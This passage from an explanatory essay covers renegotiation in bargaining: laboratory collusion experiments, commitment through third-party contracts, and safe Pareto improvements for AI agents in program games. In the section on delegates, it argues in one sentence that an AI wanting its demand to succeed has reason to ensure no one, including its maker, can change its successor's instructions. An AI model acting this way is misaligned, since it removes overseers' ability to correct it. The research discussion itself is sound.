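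Pass and shelat also find that it can help if some players refuse to renegotiate. They consider people who each hold part of a secret and want to learn the whole, but prefer that few others learn it. If the number of rounds is fixed, no renegotiation-safe procedure lets them recover the secret together, because the last message is not worth sending, and without it neither is the one before, and so on back to the first. Pass and shelat construct a procedure that comes arbitrarily close to being safe, as long as at least two participants never renegotiate.

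### Renegotiation in the laboratory

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested whether threats lose their force when players can talk again. They recruited 346 students at Case Western Reserve University to play a two-period game based on price competition. Both players chose a low, medium or high price in each period, though the instructions used neutral labels.

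In the first period, two players who chose the high price got 60 points each. One who undercut with the medium price got 114. In the second period, the players got 120 each if both chose high, 90 each if both chose medium and 30 each if both chose low, and all three of these outcomes were equilibria. The best available cheat therefore had these consequences:

| What happens in both periods | Total points |
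|---|---|
| Both choose high throughout | 180 |
| One cheats, then both choose low | 144 |
| One cheats, then both choose medium | 204 |
| One cheats, then both forgive and choose high | 234 |

Only the harshest punishment makes cheating unprofitable, and it leaves the victim 90 points worse off than forgiving would. If players always negotiate their way back to the best outcome, as the theory assumes, nobody should expect the punishment, and cooperation in the first period should disappear.

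Each student played 20 rounds of this two-period game, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4% of choices in the first period were high. Cooper and Kühn then allowed different groups different kinds of communication:

| Communication from round 11 | Students | High prices in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Almost disappeared |
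| One proposal for the first period | 68 | Rose, then almost disappeared |
| One proposal for both periods, including a response to cheating | 74 | Rose, then fell to 12% |
| Free chat before the first period | 64 | Fell, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before each period | 76 | Highest of all, with no decline |

The last group could renegotiate, and it cooperated the most, contrary to the prediction, though the results supported much of the reasoning behind it. When one player cheated on an agreement to choose high, at least one of the pair proposed high prices for the second period in 89% of cases. After such a proposal, both players chose high in 64% of pairs. Victims also punished cheating less often, with 65% choosing high afterwards, compared with 45% in the group that could chat only at the start. Cheating was therefore profitable on average, and by rounds 15 and 16 it brought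 an extra 35 points.

Cooper and Kühn attribute the cooperation to verbal punishment. Of the players who were cheated, 73% rebuked their partner, often harshly. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." A rebuke does the sender almost no harm, so the sender has no reason to negotiate it away. The punishments that survive Farrell and Maskin's test are similar in this way, although their theory covers only the payoffs in the game.

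This explanation is partly an inference, because the students who seemed to fear a rebuke almost never received one. Of the 76 students who could renegotiate, 56 were never rebuked, and they cheated on only 2% of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49% of theirs, and this rate rose slightly, to 52%, after their first rebuke, so rebukes evidently did little to restrain them. Cooper and Kühn caution that a population with more players like these 20, such as managers in competing firms, might not sustain cooperation.

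Experiments with restricted messages support the explanation. In a follow-up, Cooper and Kühn let players renegotiate only by sending a proposed choice for the second period, so they could not rebuke each other. Cooperation neither rose nor fell. They also report that Andersson and Wengström (2010) found less cooperation with renegotiation in a similar experiment with restricted messages, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

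Artificial agents that care only about their payoffs would resemble the 20 persistent cheaters more than the other 56 students. High prices were also every student's favourite outcome for the second period, so the students had no division to argue over when they renegotiated, unlike two agents dividing 100 units after a clash.

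## Commitments made through a delegate whose contract can be rewritten

Two bargainers will not renegotiate a 60–40 settlement, because the side with 60 units would have to agree. But many commitments rest on a contract with a third party, which can be changed without the opponent's consent. The buyer in Schelling's example made a bet with an outsider. A firm might promise to pay a lender or a union if it gives way to a competitor, or leave the decision to a manager whose pay rewards aggression. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes sending an agent with irreversible instructions as a way for a player to commit. If the player and the agent can still change the instructions, the opponent has to judge whether they will.

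### A penalty for accommodating an entrant

Suppose one firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters and the incumbent fights, perhaps with a price war, each firm loses 1. If the incumbent accommodates the rival instead, the incumbent earns 1 and the rival earns 2. Since the incumbent would rather accommodate, the rival enters.

To prevent this, the incumbent signs a public contract to pay a third party 3 if it ever accommodates. If the rival enters anyway, the possible results are:

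| What the incumbent does | Incumbent | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Accommodates and pays the penalty | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Pays 1 to cancel the penalty, then accommodates | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If nobody can change the contract, the incumbent will fight if the rival enters, because losing 1 is better than losing 2. The rival foresees this and stays out, so the incumbent never has to fight or pay.

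If the incumbent and the third party can change the contract, the threat to fight is not credible. The third party gets nothing if the incumbent fights, so it would accept any payment to cancel the penalty, and the incumbent gains by paying anything less than 2. They therefore cancel the penalty after entry, and a rival who expects this enters. Raising the penalty to 300 would make no difference, because the third party would never collect it and so would lose nothing by giving it up.

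Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, compare this kind of problem to a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the test has served its purpose, and everyone would rather cancel it. Pupils who expect this may not study. Courts do not usually interfere when both parties want to replace a contract.

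The same reasoning applies beyond entry games. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains that contracts with third parties have no strategic effect if nothing obstructs renegotiation. The only possible outcomes are then the subgame-perfect outcomes of the original game, in which no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out.

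The rival may enter even if it is unsure that the contract will be cancelled. If it puts the chance of cancellation at *r*, its expected payoff from entering is 2*r* − (1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 1, so it enters whenever *r* is above one-third. If it enters and the contract turns out to be firm, the incumbent fights and both lose.

### Contracts that the opponent cannot see

Even a fixed contract may have little effect if it is secret. The opponent cannot respond to terms it does not know, so a player gains nothing by choosing terms to influence the opponent. Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that unobservable contracts with agents cannot serve as commitments, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes, if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the agent and the employer must have the same preferences over income and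 effort.

Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. Contract terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may then also serve as commitments. For example, a bonus that makes a sales manager work harder might also make her compete more aggressively, and rivals could expect this without reading her contract.

His negative result also allows for threats that would otherwise be empty. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by changing its own strategy, and the incumbent never has to carry out its threat if the rival stays out. Even without a contract, the entry game therefore has a Nash equilibrium in which the incumbent would fight entry and the rival stays out. Gerratana and Koçkesen report later work showing that a secret contract can make such a threat credible, provided nobody can renegotiate it. However, the outcome in which the rival enters and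 the incumbent accommodates also remains an equilibrium, so whether a secret contract deters entry depends on what the rival expects.

### Private information as a barrier to renegotiation

The incumbent and the third party can easily cancel the penalty because both know what they will gain. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) showed that private information can prevent this. In the model, an incumbent promises its workers high severance pay, which makes dismissing them expensive, so the firm would keep production high after a rival entered. If the firm and its workers have the same information, they rewrite the contract after entry, so it does not deter entry, but if one side has private information, some of the excess production can survive renegotiation.

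Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, analyse an entry game that shows how this works. The incumbent may have low or high costs, and only the incumbent learns which. Suppose the low-cost incumbent has the payoffs in the earlier example, while the high-cost one loses 3 by fighting. The penalty for accommodating is still 3:

| | Low-cost incumbent | High-cost incumbent |
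|---|---|---|
| Result of fighting | −1 | −3 |
| Result of accommodating and paying | −2 | −2 |
| Better choice | Fight | Accommodate |
| Third party receives | 0 | 3 |

After entry, a low-cost incumbent would pay up to 2 to cancel the penalty. But a high-cost incumbent would make the same offer, because it would rather pay 2 than 3. A third party that suspects high costs will refuse the offer and wait to collect the penalty of 3. The low-cost incumbent won't pay that much to cancel, so it has to fight. The rival stays out if the chance of low costs is above two-thirds.

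Here a larger penalty would weaken the commitment. With a penalty of 5, both kinds of incumbent would fight, so the third party could never expect to be paid and would accept 1 from either of them to cancel the contract. The penalty of 3 survives renegotiation only because the high-cost incumbent sometimes pays it. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that "credibility requires tolerance for some scenarios".

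The third party must also be suspicious enough to refuse the incumbent's offer. If there is an 80% chance that costs are low, it expects only 0.6 from the existing contract and should accept an offer of 1, unless it treats the offer itself as a sign of high costs. Gerratana and Koçkesen's test requires only that some belief would justify refusing. Reading the offer as a sign of high costs is reasonable, since the offer would save a high-cost incumbent 2 and a low-cost one only 1, but other beliefs are reasonable too. The commitment is more secure if the high-cost incumbent has much more to lose. If fighting would cost it 14, the penalty could be 12, and the third party would then expect 2.4 from keeping the contract, which is more than a low-cost incumbent would ever pay.

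Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that take on debt to commit themselves to aggressive production. Renegotiation may undermine the commitment when borrower and lender have the same information, but generally does not when their information differs.

In *Competing Vertical Structures*, by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), two employers publicly announce contracts with their agents, and each pair can then secretly rewrite its contract. The agents have private information and choose their actions simultaneously, which makes the model closer to a commitment race than Dewatripont's. An announcement can still influence the other side in some games, depending on how each agent's best action changes with the other's and on whether one agent's action helps or harms the opposing employer. Surprisingly, these commitment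 effects depend on renegotiation in their model.

### When the third party cannot see the opponent's move

The third party may also be unsure what the opponent has done. For example, a bank may know how much capacity its borrower has added but not how much the borrower's competitors have added. Gerratana and Koçkesen examine this case in their 2009 paper and its 2012 published version, *Strategic Effects of Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*.

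One example is a small ultimatum game. The responder can receive an offer worth 1 or an offer worth 3, and gets nothing if she refuses. If she contracts to pay a third party 2 whenever she accepts an offer, she will refuse the low offer, which would leave her with −1, and accept the high one, which would leave her with 1. The proposer therefore makes the high offer. The third party expects to receive 2, so it can pay her nearly 2 in advance, and she ends up with almost 3.

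If the proposer makes the low offer anyway, the responder would like to cancel the penalty and accept, and she could pay the third party up to 1 to do so. But the third party cannot see the offer. It expects a generous one, in which case she would owe it 2, so it refuses. Gerratana and Koçkesen find that renegotiable contracts of this kind can sustain any offer in the ultimatum game, however many possible offers there are.

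The other example is a game in which two players want to make matching choices but disagree about which match is best. The second player would benefit from committing to her favourite choice whatever the first does. But if the first player chooses the other option, the second gets 1 by matching it and nothing by keeping her commitment. Her contract requires the same choice in every case, so the third party knows what it will receive and accepts half a unit more to change the contract, without knowing what the first player did. The first player foresees this and ignores the second player's commitment.

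A fixed demand in the 100-unit example fails for the same reason if the agents move in turn. Suppose A has already demanded 60, and B has a contract that requires it to demand 60 whatever A does. B would get 40 by giving way and nothing by insisting. The third party expects the same fee in every case, so B can buy its release for slightly more than that fee. A contract to refuse only bad offers can therefore survive renegotiation in cases where B would buy its way out of a fixed demand.

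### A race with nothing to win

If agents can rewrite every contract that commits them, and all of them know it, committing first brings no advantage. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A signs a contract to pay a third party 55 if A accepts less than 60. B makes no commitment and offers A 50. Accepting would leave A with −5, so A would refuse if the contract were firm. But A and the third party can share 50 units if they cancel the contract, and B knows this, so B has no more reason to concede 60 than it had before A signed. If A pays the third party 5 for its release, A ends up with 45, less than the 50 it would have got without a contract.

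This supports the reply that renegotiation would stop capable agents from racing, but the condition is hard to meet. If B wrongly thinks A's contract is firm, B gives way and A benefits from having signed it. If the contract is firm and B wrongly expects A to cancel it, they clash.

Occasional failures of renegotiation could restart the race. An agent whose bond might survive renegotiation is in much the same position as a player in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. If committing uses up 1% of the pie in that model, renegotiation would have to succeed about 98% of the time to remove the temptation to commit.

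The effect of renegotiation also depends on when it stops. In *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, Merzoni considers two firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts, but only until those contracts become common knowledge at the start of competition. The final contracts are no less binding and keep their strategic value, and the owners can use them to coordinate on a wide range of outcomes, including the one with the highest joint profit. This benefit depends on an orderly period before the contracts take effect, which agents in a commitment race may not have.

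### The search for bonds that nobody can rewrite

An incumbent that knows its penalty will be cancelled has a reason to look for a stronger one. Dewatripont and Maskin consider a contract under which the original parties forfeit a large sum to an outsider if they ever renegotiate. But the outsider can be bribed too. In the entry example, cancelling the penalty creates a gain of 2, and the outsider gets nothing unless the others renegotiate, so it should accept a small part of that gain and waive the forfeit. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this would make a reputation for incorruptibility valuable, and that a market might develop for third parties known for their integrity.

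Parties can also remove their own means of renegotiating. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a lender who wants to discourage bad projects. Such a project needs $1 in each of two periods and returns, say, $1.50 at the end, so it loses 50 cents overall. But once the first dollar is spent, a second dollar brings in $1.50, and a lender with money available will provide it. Entrepreneurs with bad projects know this and apply. A lender without enough capital for a second loan cannot rescue them. The entrepreneur could try another lender, but a newcomer would know less about the project and the first lender might take advantage of that, so a rescue is less likely. The same arrangement can discourage good projects that take a long time to pay off.

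Another method is to cut off communication. The economist Jerry Green, in *Commitments with Third Parties*, finds that a bargainer can do better by hiring an agent than by bargaining alone only if it can cut off contact with the agent, or cut the agent off from the opponent. This extends Schelling's point about the advantage of being unreachable. It also means that a bargainer gains power by closing the channel through which the two sides could resolve a clash.

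These models concern firms, workers and lenders, but they are relevant to DiGiovanni's example of AIs that lock their successors into demanding 60% of a resource, because such a successor is a delegate with fixed instructions. If its maker, or anyone else, can still change the instructions after a clash becomes apparent, a counterpart who knows this has less reason to give way. An AI that wants the demand to succeed therefore has a reason to make sure that no one, including itself, can change the instructions.

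## Programs that renegotiate after their demands clash

A commitment that nobody can rewrite may still include terms for renegotiation. An AI could bind its successor to demand 60 units, but let it accept something better for both sides if their demands clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) give the most developed formal treatment of this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. They prove that, under certain assumptions about what agents expect of each other, no agent loses by adding such a clause, and the clauses together rule out the worst conflicts.

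### Safe Pareto improvements

Their work builds on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which change how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea goes back to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Oesterheld proposed giving an AI a "surrogate goal", a new goal it would care about slightly more than its existing one. Anyone trying to extort the AI would then threaten the surrogate goal, and carrying out the threat would not damage what the AI originally valued.

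In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a formal account of SPIs for people who delegate a game to representatives. These people cannot assign probabilities to how their representatives will play, so they look for new instructions that would help, or at least do no harm, however the representatives play. Suppose two representatives might go to war over a territory, and both sides know that side A would win 70% of the time. The two sides could tell their representatives to hold a lottery that gives A a 70% chance instead. Each side would have the same chance of getting the territory as in a war, and both would avoid the damage of fighting.

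Such an arrangement works only if both sides want to take part and agree on which arrangement to use. B might, for example, insist on a 50–50 lottery instead. DiGiovanni and colleagues address both problems for agents that have definite expectations and maximise their expected payoff.

### Programs that read each other and still clash

The setting is a program game, in which two players simultaneously submit programs that can read each other before acting. The programs can therefore make conditional commitments like those in the commitment folk theorem, but the players still have to coordinate on the same outcome.

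The Scheduling Game shows how they can fail. Two people leave it to their AI assistants to choose a time for a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot. With Player 1's payoff first, the results are:

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 chooses Slot 1 | Player 2 chooses Slot 2 | Player 2 chooses Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Slot 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
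| Slot 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Player 1 might hope to face an accommodating program, which gives way by choosing Slot 1 if the other program reads "always Slot 1" and otherwise holds out by choosing Slot 2. Player 1's best reply is "always Slot 1", which yields a payoff of 3. Any other reply yields at most 1, because the accommodating program then chooses Slot 2.

But Player 2 may have submitted the stubborn program "always Slot 2". Against that program, Player 1 gets 0 from "always Slot 1" and 1 from giving way. Suppose Player 1 assigns probability *h* to Player 2 having submitted the accommodating program and 1 − *h* to the stubborn one. "Always Slot 1" then has an expected payoff of 3*h*, and no alternative has one above 1, so Player 1 should be stubborn whenever *h* is above one-third. The same reasoning applies to Player 2. If both players assign more than a one-third chance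 to the other accommodating, both submit stubborn programs and they get (0, 0).

DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a "subjective equilibrium", in which each player's program is best given that player's beliefs, which may be wrong. Being able to read code doesn't prevent the failure, because neither player can switch programs after seeing the other's.

### Adding a renegotiation clause

A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and a "renegotiation function", which assigns to every outcome a replacement at least as good for both players. It runs as follows:

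1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it is not, run the default against it and stop.
2. Work out the default outcome, which is what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. Look up the replacement that each program's function assigns to that outcome.
4. If both functions name the same replacement, play the corresponding part in it. If they differ, act as in the default outcome.

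In the Scheduling Game, both players could keep their stubborn defaults and name Slot 3 as the replacement for any mismatch. Each program would find that the defaults lead to different slots and that both functions name Slot 3, so it would choose Slot 3. Each player would get 1 instead of nothing.

The outcome that agents renegotiate to need not be peaceful. In an example from DiGiovanni's research agenda, two agents bargain over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share, and B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation clauses, they might still fight for control, but without the doomsday device.

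Proposition 1 in the 2025 paper proves that adding the same renegotiation function to both players' programs is an SPI. This follows from the definitions, since renegotiation changes an outcome only when both programs name the same improvement on it. The proposition does not show that either player would choose to add such a function.

Proposition 2 shows that renegotiating is never worse for a player than not renegotiating. Suppose the best program for a player's beliefs does not renegotiate. The player can use that program as the default inside a renegotiation program. If the opponent does not renegotiate, or names a different replacement, the player gets what it would have got anyway. If both name the same replacement, the player does at least as well as before. If players also prefer renegotiating when the expected payoffs are equal, as DiGiovanni and colleagues suppose, everyone will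 use a renegotiation program.

The proof assumes that opponents will not punish renegotiation. When two programs do not end up renegotiating, each must respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default program inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that players would respond differently to programs that treat them the same way.

However, the assumption excludes the accommodating program in their own example, if that program is read literally. It gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1". Once Player 1 puts this text inside a renegotiation program, the code no longer matches, so the accommodating program chooses Slot 2 and Player 1 loses the payoff of 3 it hoped for. Proposition 2 applies only if the accommodating program can inspect the renegotiation program and recognise the stubborn default inside it.

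### Which improvement?

The players may disagree about the replacement just as they disagreed about the slot. If Player 1's function replaces a mismatch with Slot 1 and Player 2's replaces it with Slot 2, they still get (0, 0). Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the default outcome. If the two sets overlap, a rule called a selection function picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the default outcome stands. A player can therefore ask for its favourite outcome while remaining willing to accept less.

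But adding a modest outcome to the set can backfire. Suppose Player 2 would accept a lottery with a two-thirds chance of meeting in Slot 1 and a one-third chance of no meeting, which is worth 2 to Player 1 and about 0.67 to Player 2. If Player 1 also lists Slot 3, and Player 2 accepts that too, the rule may pick Slot 3, which is worth only 1 to Player 1. Against a tougher opponent, however, listing Slot 3 might be the only way for Player 1 to get anything. The solution is to make the sets conditional, so that each program reads the other's renegotiation terms and can list Slot 3 only where it would not displace something better.

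The players also need the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the choice of function shouldn't create another conflict, because players can achieve any outcome under any selection function by narrowing their sets to that outcome alone. A player should therefore expect to do equally well under each function. The players still have to coordinate on one, but this is more like choosing a common programming language than dividing a pie.

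### The Pareto meet minimum

These programs can guarantee each player its "Pareto meet minimum" (PMM), which is its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each player's worst efficient outcome is the other's favourite slot, which gives it 1. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as Slot 3.

In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) explain the result with a game called Costly War. Two nations, Aliceland and Bobbesia, can divide a territory worth 100 however they like, but if they fail to agree, they fight a war that costs each of them 50. The worst efficient outcome for either nation is to give up the whole territory, which leaves it with 0. The PMM is therefore (0, 0), and the guarantee saves each nation from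 losing 50.

What the guarantee is worth depends on how a clash compares with complete surrender:

| Game | Each player's payoff in a clash | Each player's range across efficient outcomes | PMM for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Costly War | −50 | 0 to 100 | 0 |
| 100 units, where the only hard demand is for 60 | 0 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| 100 units, where agents can demand any amount | 0 | 0 to 100 | 0 |

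In the last game the guarantee does not help, because an agent gets 0 whether it surrenders everything or clashes. The result protects agents from conflicts worse than total defeat, such as mutual annihilation, but not from wasting everything they might have shared.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3 applies to any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its PMM payoff. Under the theorem's assumptions, both players can extend the sets in their programs so that each gets at least its PMM payoff. The extended programs are also a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs.

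Each player extends its set by adding every outcome that meets two conditions:

- The opponent gets exactly its PMM payoff, or exactly what it would otherwise have got if that is more.
- The player itself gets at least its own PMM payoff, and at least what it would otherwise have got.

After a clash in the Scheduling Game, Player 1 adds every outcome that gives Player 2 exactly 1 and Player 1 between 1 and 3. Player 2 adds every outcome that gives Player 1 exactly 1 and Player 2 between 1 and 3. The only payoff pair they both add is (1, 1).

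The proof first shows that a player never loses by making these additions. If the opponent accepts none of them, the result does not change. If the opponent accepts some, each is at least as good for both players as the result they would otherwise have reached. The proof assumes that the selection function is "transitive", meaning that adding such outcomes to the overlap cannot make the final choice worse for either player. If both players made their additions and one still got less than its PMM payoff, their additions would overlap at an outcome that gives both at least their PMM payoffs. The programs would then have chosen that outcome, so both players must get at least their PMM payoffs.

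Each player must also believe that its additions will not lead the opponent to withdraw outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this belief by arguing that none of the additions makes the opponent better off at the player's expense, so the opponent has no reason to hold out for one. A more generous offer would give it a reason. For example, if Player 1 also listed a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player, Player 2 might remove Slot 1 from its own set to get 2 instead of 1.

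### Why nothing better is certain

The guarantee in Costly War goes no further than (0, 0), even though both nations would prefer a division of the territory, because the misplaced hope that caused the original clash can also prevent them from agreeing on a division. If Aliceland is almost certain that Bobbesia will accept Aliceland's favourite division in place of war, Aliceland does best to hold out for it. Bobbesia may believe the same about Aliceland, and then neither gets any of the territory.

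More rounds of renegotiation do not solve this. By Proposition 5, players can renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds, make both sides strictly better off in every round, and still finish arbitrarily close to the PMM. In Costly War, each nation might raise the most it will let the other have by 0.1 in each of ten rounds, because it expects the other to offer almost everything in the last round. They would finish with 1 each, leaving 98 of the 100 unused.

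### What the guarantee takes for granted

The theorem assumes that both players know all the payoffs, have agreed to play the program game, and can read each other's code perfectly. They must also be able to tell from the code what a program would have done in other circumstances. DiGiovanni explains that an agent might otherwise worry that its offer of a better fallback had led the other side to demand more. Participation independence is meant to remove that worry. An agent with this property demands the same whether or not its counterpart agrees to renegotiate.

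The assumption that agents submit their programs simultaneously fits a commitment race reasonably well when neither agent can see what the other has done, but less well when one can broadcast its commitment to try to influence the other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but says it needs more careful checking. The programs must also read each other before any conflict begins. If one agent has already locked in a demand with no renegotiation clause, the other has nothing to renegotiate with.

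The weakest part of the argument is the belief that opponents will not bargain harder. In a 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with finding a flaw in Algorithm 2, the procedure that uses conditional sets. The flaw is that an extended program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses such a procedure, no matter how aggressively that opponent renegotiates.

The Scheduling Game shows why this invites exploitation. After a clash, Player 2 can accept Slot 1, which is worth 1, or hold out for Slot 2, which is worth 3 if Player 1 gives in. Let *y* be the chance that Player 1 gives in. Player 2's expected payoffs are:

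- accepting Slot 1: 1
- holding out, with no fallback: 3*y*
- holding out, with a fallback of Slot 3: 3*y* + (1 − *y*) = 1 + 2*y*

The fallback makes holding out better for Player 2 however small *y* is, whereas without it Player 2 should hold out only if *y* is above one-third. Player 1 may therefore get 1 when it would have got 3 by offering nothing. Since Player 2 gains by holding out, Player 1 has no good reason to assume that it won't.

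The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to opponents that do not bargain harder against programs that offer it. If Player 2 held out, they would then lose Slot 3 and face the original gamble. DiGiovanni thinks this change is probably straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

A second objection, which the agenda credits to James Faville and Finnveden, still applies after the repair. Agents may base their demands on crude information, such as whether an opponent renegotiates at all, because they fear that looking more closely would expose them to exploitation. An agent that refuses to renegotiate might then demand more from those that do. Withholding the fallback would not deter this agent, since it never expected to use one.

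### The justification gap

Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. To show that a plan is an SPI, one compares it with a default plan. But an agent that can change its plan has many other options, and one of them may be better than both the SPI and the default.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original framework, as DiGiovanni describes it, the delegates by default play the true game, and an SPI replaces that game with a modified one that is better for everyone. The modified game may not be better than every other game the delegates could have played. In the Scheduling Game, Player 1 may agree that meeting in Slot 3 is better than not meeting. But Player 1 might do better still by ordering its assistant to insist on Slot 1, and the proof that the replacement is an SPI does not rule this out.

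The 2025 theorems partly close this gap because they treat no default as special. They start with whichever program a player would choose, including one that insists on Slot 1, and show that adding renegotiation terms does not make the player worse off. This result depends on the assumptions about punishment. Oesterheld has considered another approach for surrogate goals, in which an agent adopts the goal before deciding what other commitments to make.

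### Token games

Readable code may be hard to arrange, especially when humans make the decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that rely only on promises that others can later verify were kept. In their main method, the players agree what they will do in the real game after each possible result of a "token game". They then play the token game, for example by writing down their moves and revealing them at the same time, and carry out the agreed actions. Anyone watching can see whether they keep their word, so courts or the threat of a bad reputation could enforce the agreement.

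The token game must be better than the original without changing how anyone would play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld achieve this by multiplying each player's payoffs by a fixed positive number and adding a constant. This preserves every comparison between strategies, so the players should make the same choices, and they don't have to agree on what those choices would be.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend the method to players who can also promise to pay each other. One of their examples is a lopsided version of Chicken:

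| Outcome | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive on | −9 and −9 | −6 and −9 |
| Only Player 1 drives on | 6 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| Only Player 2 drives on | 1 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 3.6 and 3 |

Each of Player 1's payoffs moves one-fifth of the way towards 6, so Player 1 gains unless it was already going to get 6. Player 2's payoffs stay the same. The players achieve these payoffs by carrying out a mixture of real outcomes and then making payments.

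Promises to destroy value can also help. Sometimes the only way to raise one player's payoff would also raise the other's and so upset the formula. Destroying the second player's gain keeps that player's payoff unchanged. However, in two-player games where ordinary token games offer no safe Pareto improvement (SPI), at most one player can benefit from this.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often the methods apply in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments offered improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. However, these games also tended to make the selection problem harder, because players who can pay each other can argue over how to share the gains.

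In the 100-unit game, where each agent either stays flexible or demands 60, their theorems show that no token game gives an SPI, even with payments or burning. The 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60 splits are all efficient, so the formula must leave payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 unchanged. A formula of this type that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so two agents whose demands clash still get nothing. Renegotiation programs can improve the outcome of a clash because they change only that outcome, but this also changes what an agent risks by making a hard demand.

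Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outside bettor. In the 100-unit game, the agents could sell a security in advance and split the price equally. They would promise that if the token game ends in a clash, they will avoid the real clash and give all 100 units to whoever holds the security. A bettor who expects a clash 4% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, would pay up to 4 units. Each agent then receives 2 units whatever happens, which raises its expected total from 48 to 50. A clash in the token game still leaves each agent with nothing beyond those 2 units, so its incentives for making a hard demand don't change.

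The scheme works only if the agents make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise they could raise the price by binding themselves to strategies that make a clash more likely. Any form of token game also needs both agents to sign a joint agreement before they play. An agent that has already locked in a demand for 60 can no longer promise to do something else after a clash.

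## How expected renegotiation changes the first demand

Agents avoid hard demands partly because they fear a damaging clash. Renegotiation makes a clash less damaging, so agents who expect it may demand more. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) harms nobody once their strategies are set, but agents may choose more aggressive strategies if they know one is available.

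### A cheaper clash in the 100-unit example

The 100-unit example can illustrate this effect, although its numbers are invented. As before, each agent either makes a hard demand for 60 or stays flexible. If both make hard demands, they now renegotiate and get *r* units each instead of nothing. If the other agent makes a hard demand with probability *p*, the two choices have these expected values:

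- hard demand: 60(1 − *p*) + *rp*
- staying flexible: 50 − 10*p*

When *r* is below 40, the hard demand is better if *p* is below 10/(50 − *r*). Without renegotiation, this threshold is 1/5. With *r* = 30, it rises to 1/2. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent makes the hard demand with exactly the threshold probability. Above *r* = 40, clashing is better than giving way, so both agents always make the hard demand. The results are:

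| Each agent's share after a clash (*r*) | Chance that each makes a hard demand | Chance of a clash | Each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 20 | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |
| 30 | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| 45 | 100% | 100% | 45 |
| 49 | 100% | 100% | 49 |

With *r* = 30, a clash wastes 40 units instead of 100, but clashes are more than six times as common. The average waste rises from 4 units to 10, so each agent expects 3 units less than it would without renegotiation. Renegotiation helps in this example only if *r* is above 48.

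The loss comes entirely from agents making the hard demand more often. If each still made it only a fifth of the time, *r* = 30 would raise its expected share to 49.2. But neither would want to keep to that rate, because against an opponent that does, a hard demand now brings 54 units on average and staying flexible brings 48.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved a guarantee that is worth 40 to each agent in this game and corresponds to the worst row of the table. Under that guarantee, an agent never gets less from a hard demand than from staying flexible, and gets 10 units more against a flexible opponent. Their theorem takes the players' beliefs as given, so it does not cover the possibility that the option to renegotiate leads agents to make harder demands and to expect them from others.

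Renegotiation is more likely to help when the original demands are extreme. If the hard demand is 80 units, each agent expects only 32 without renegotiation, so any settlement that gives each more than 32 is an improvement.

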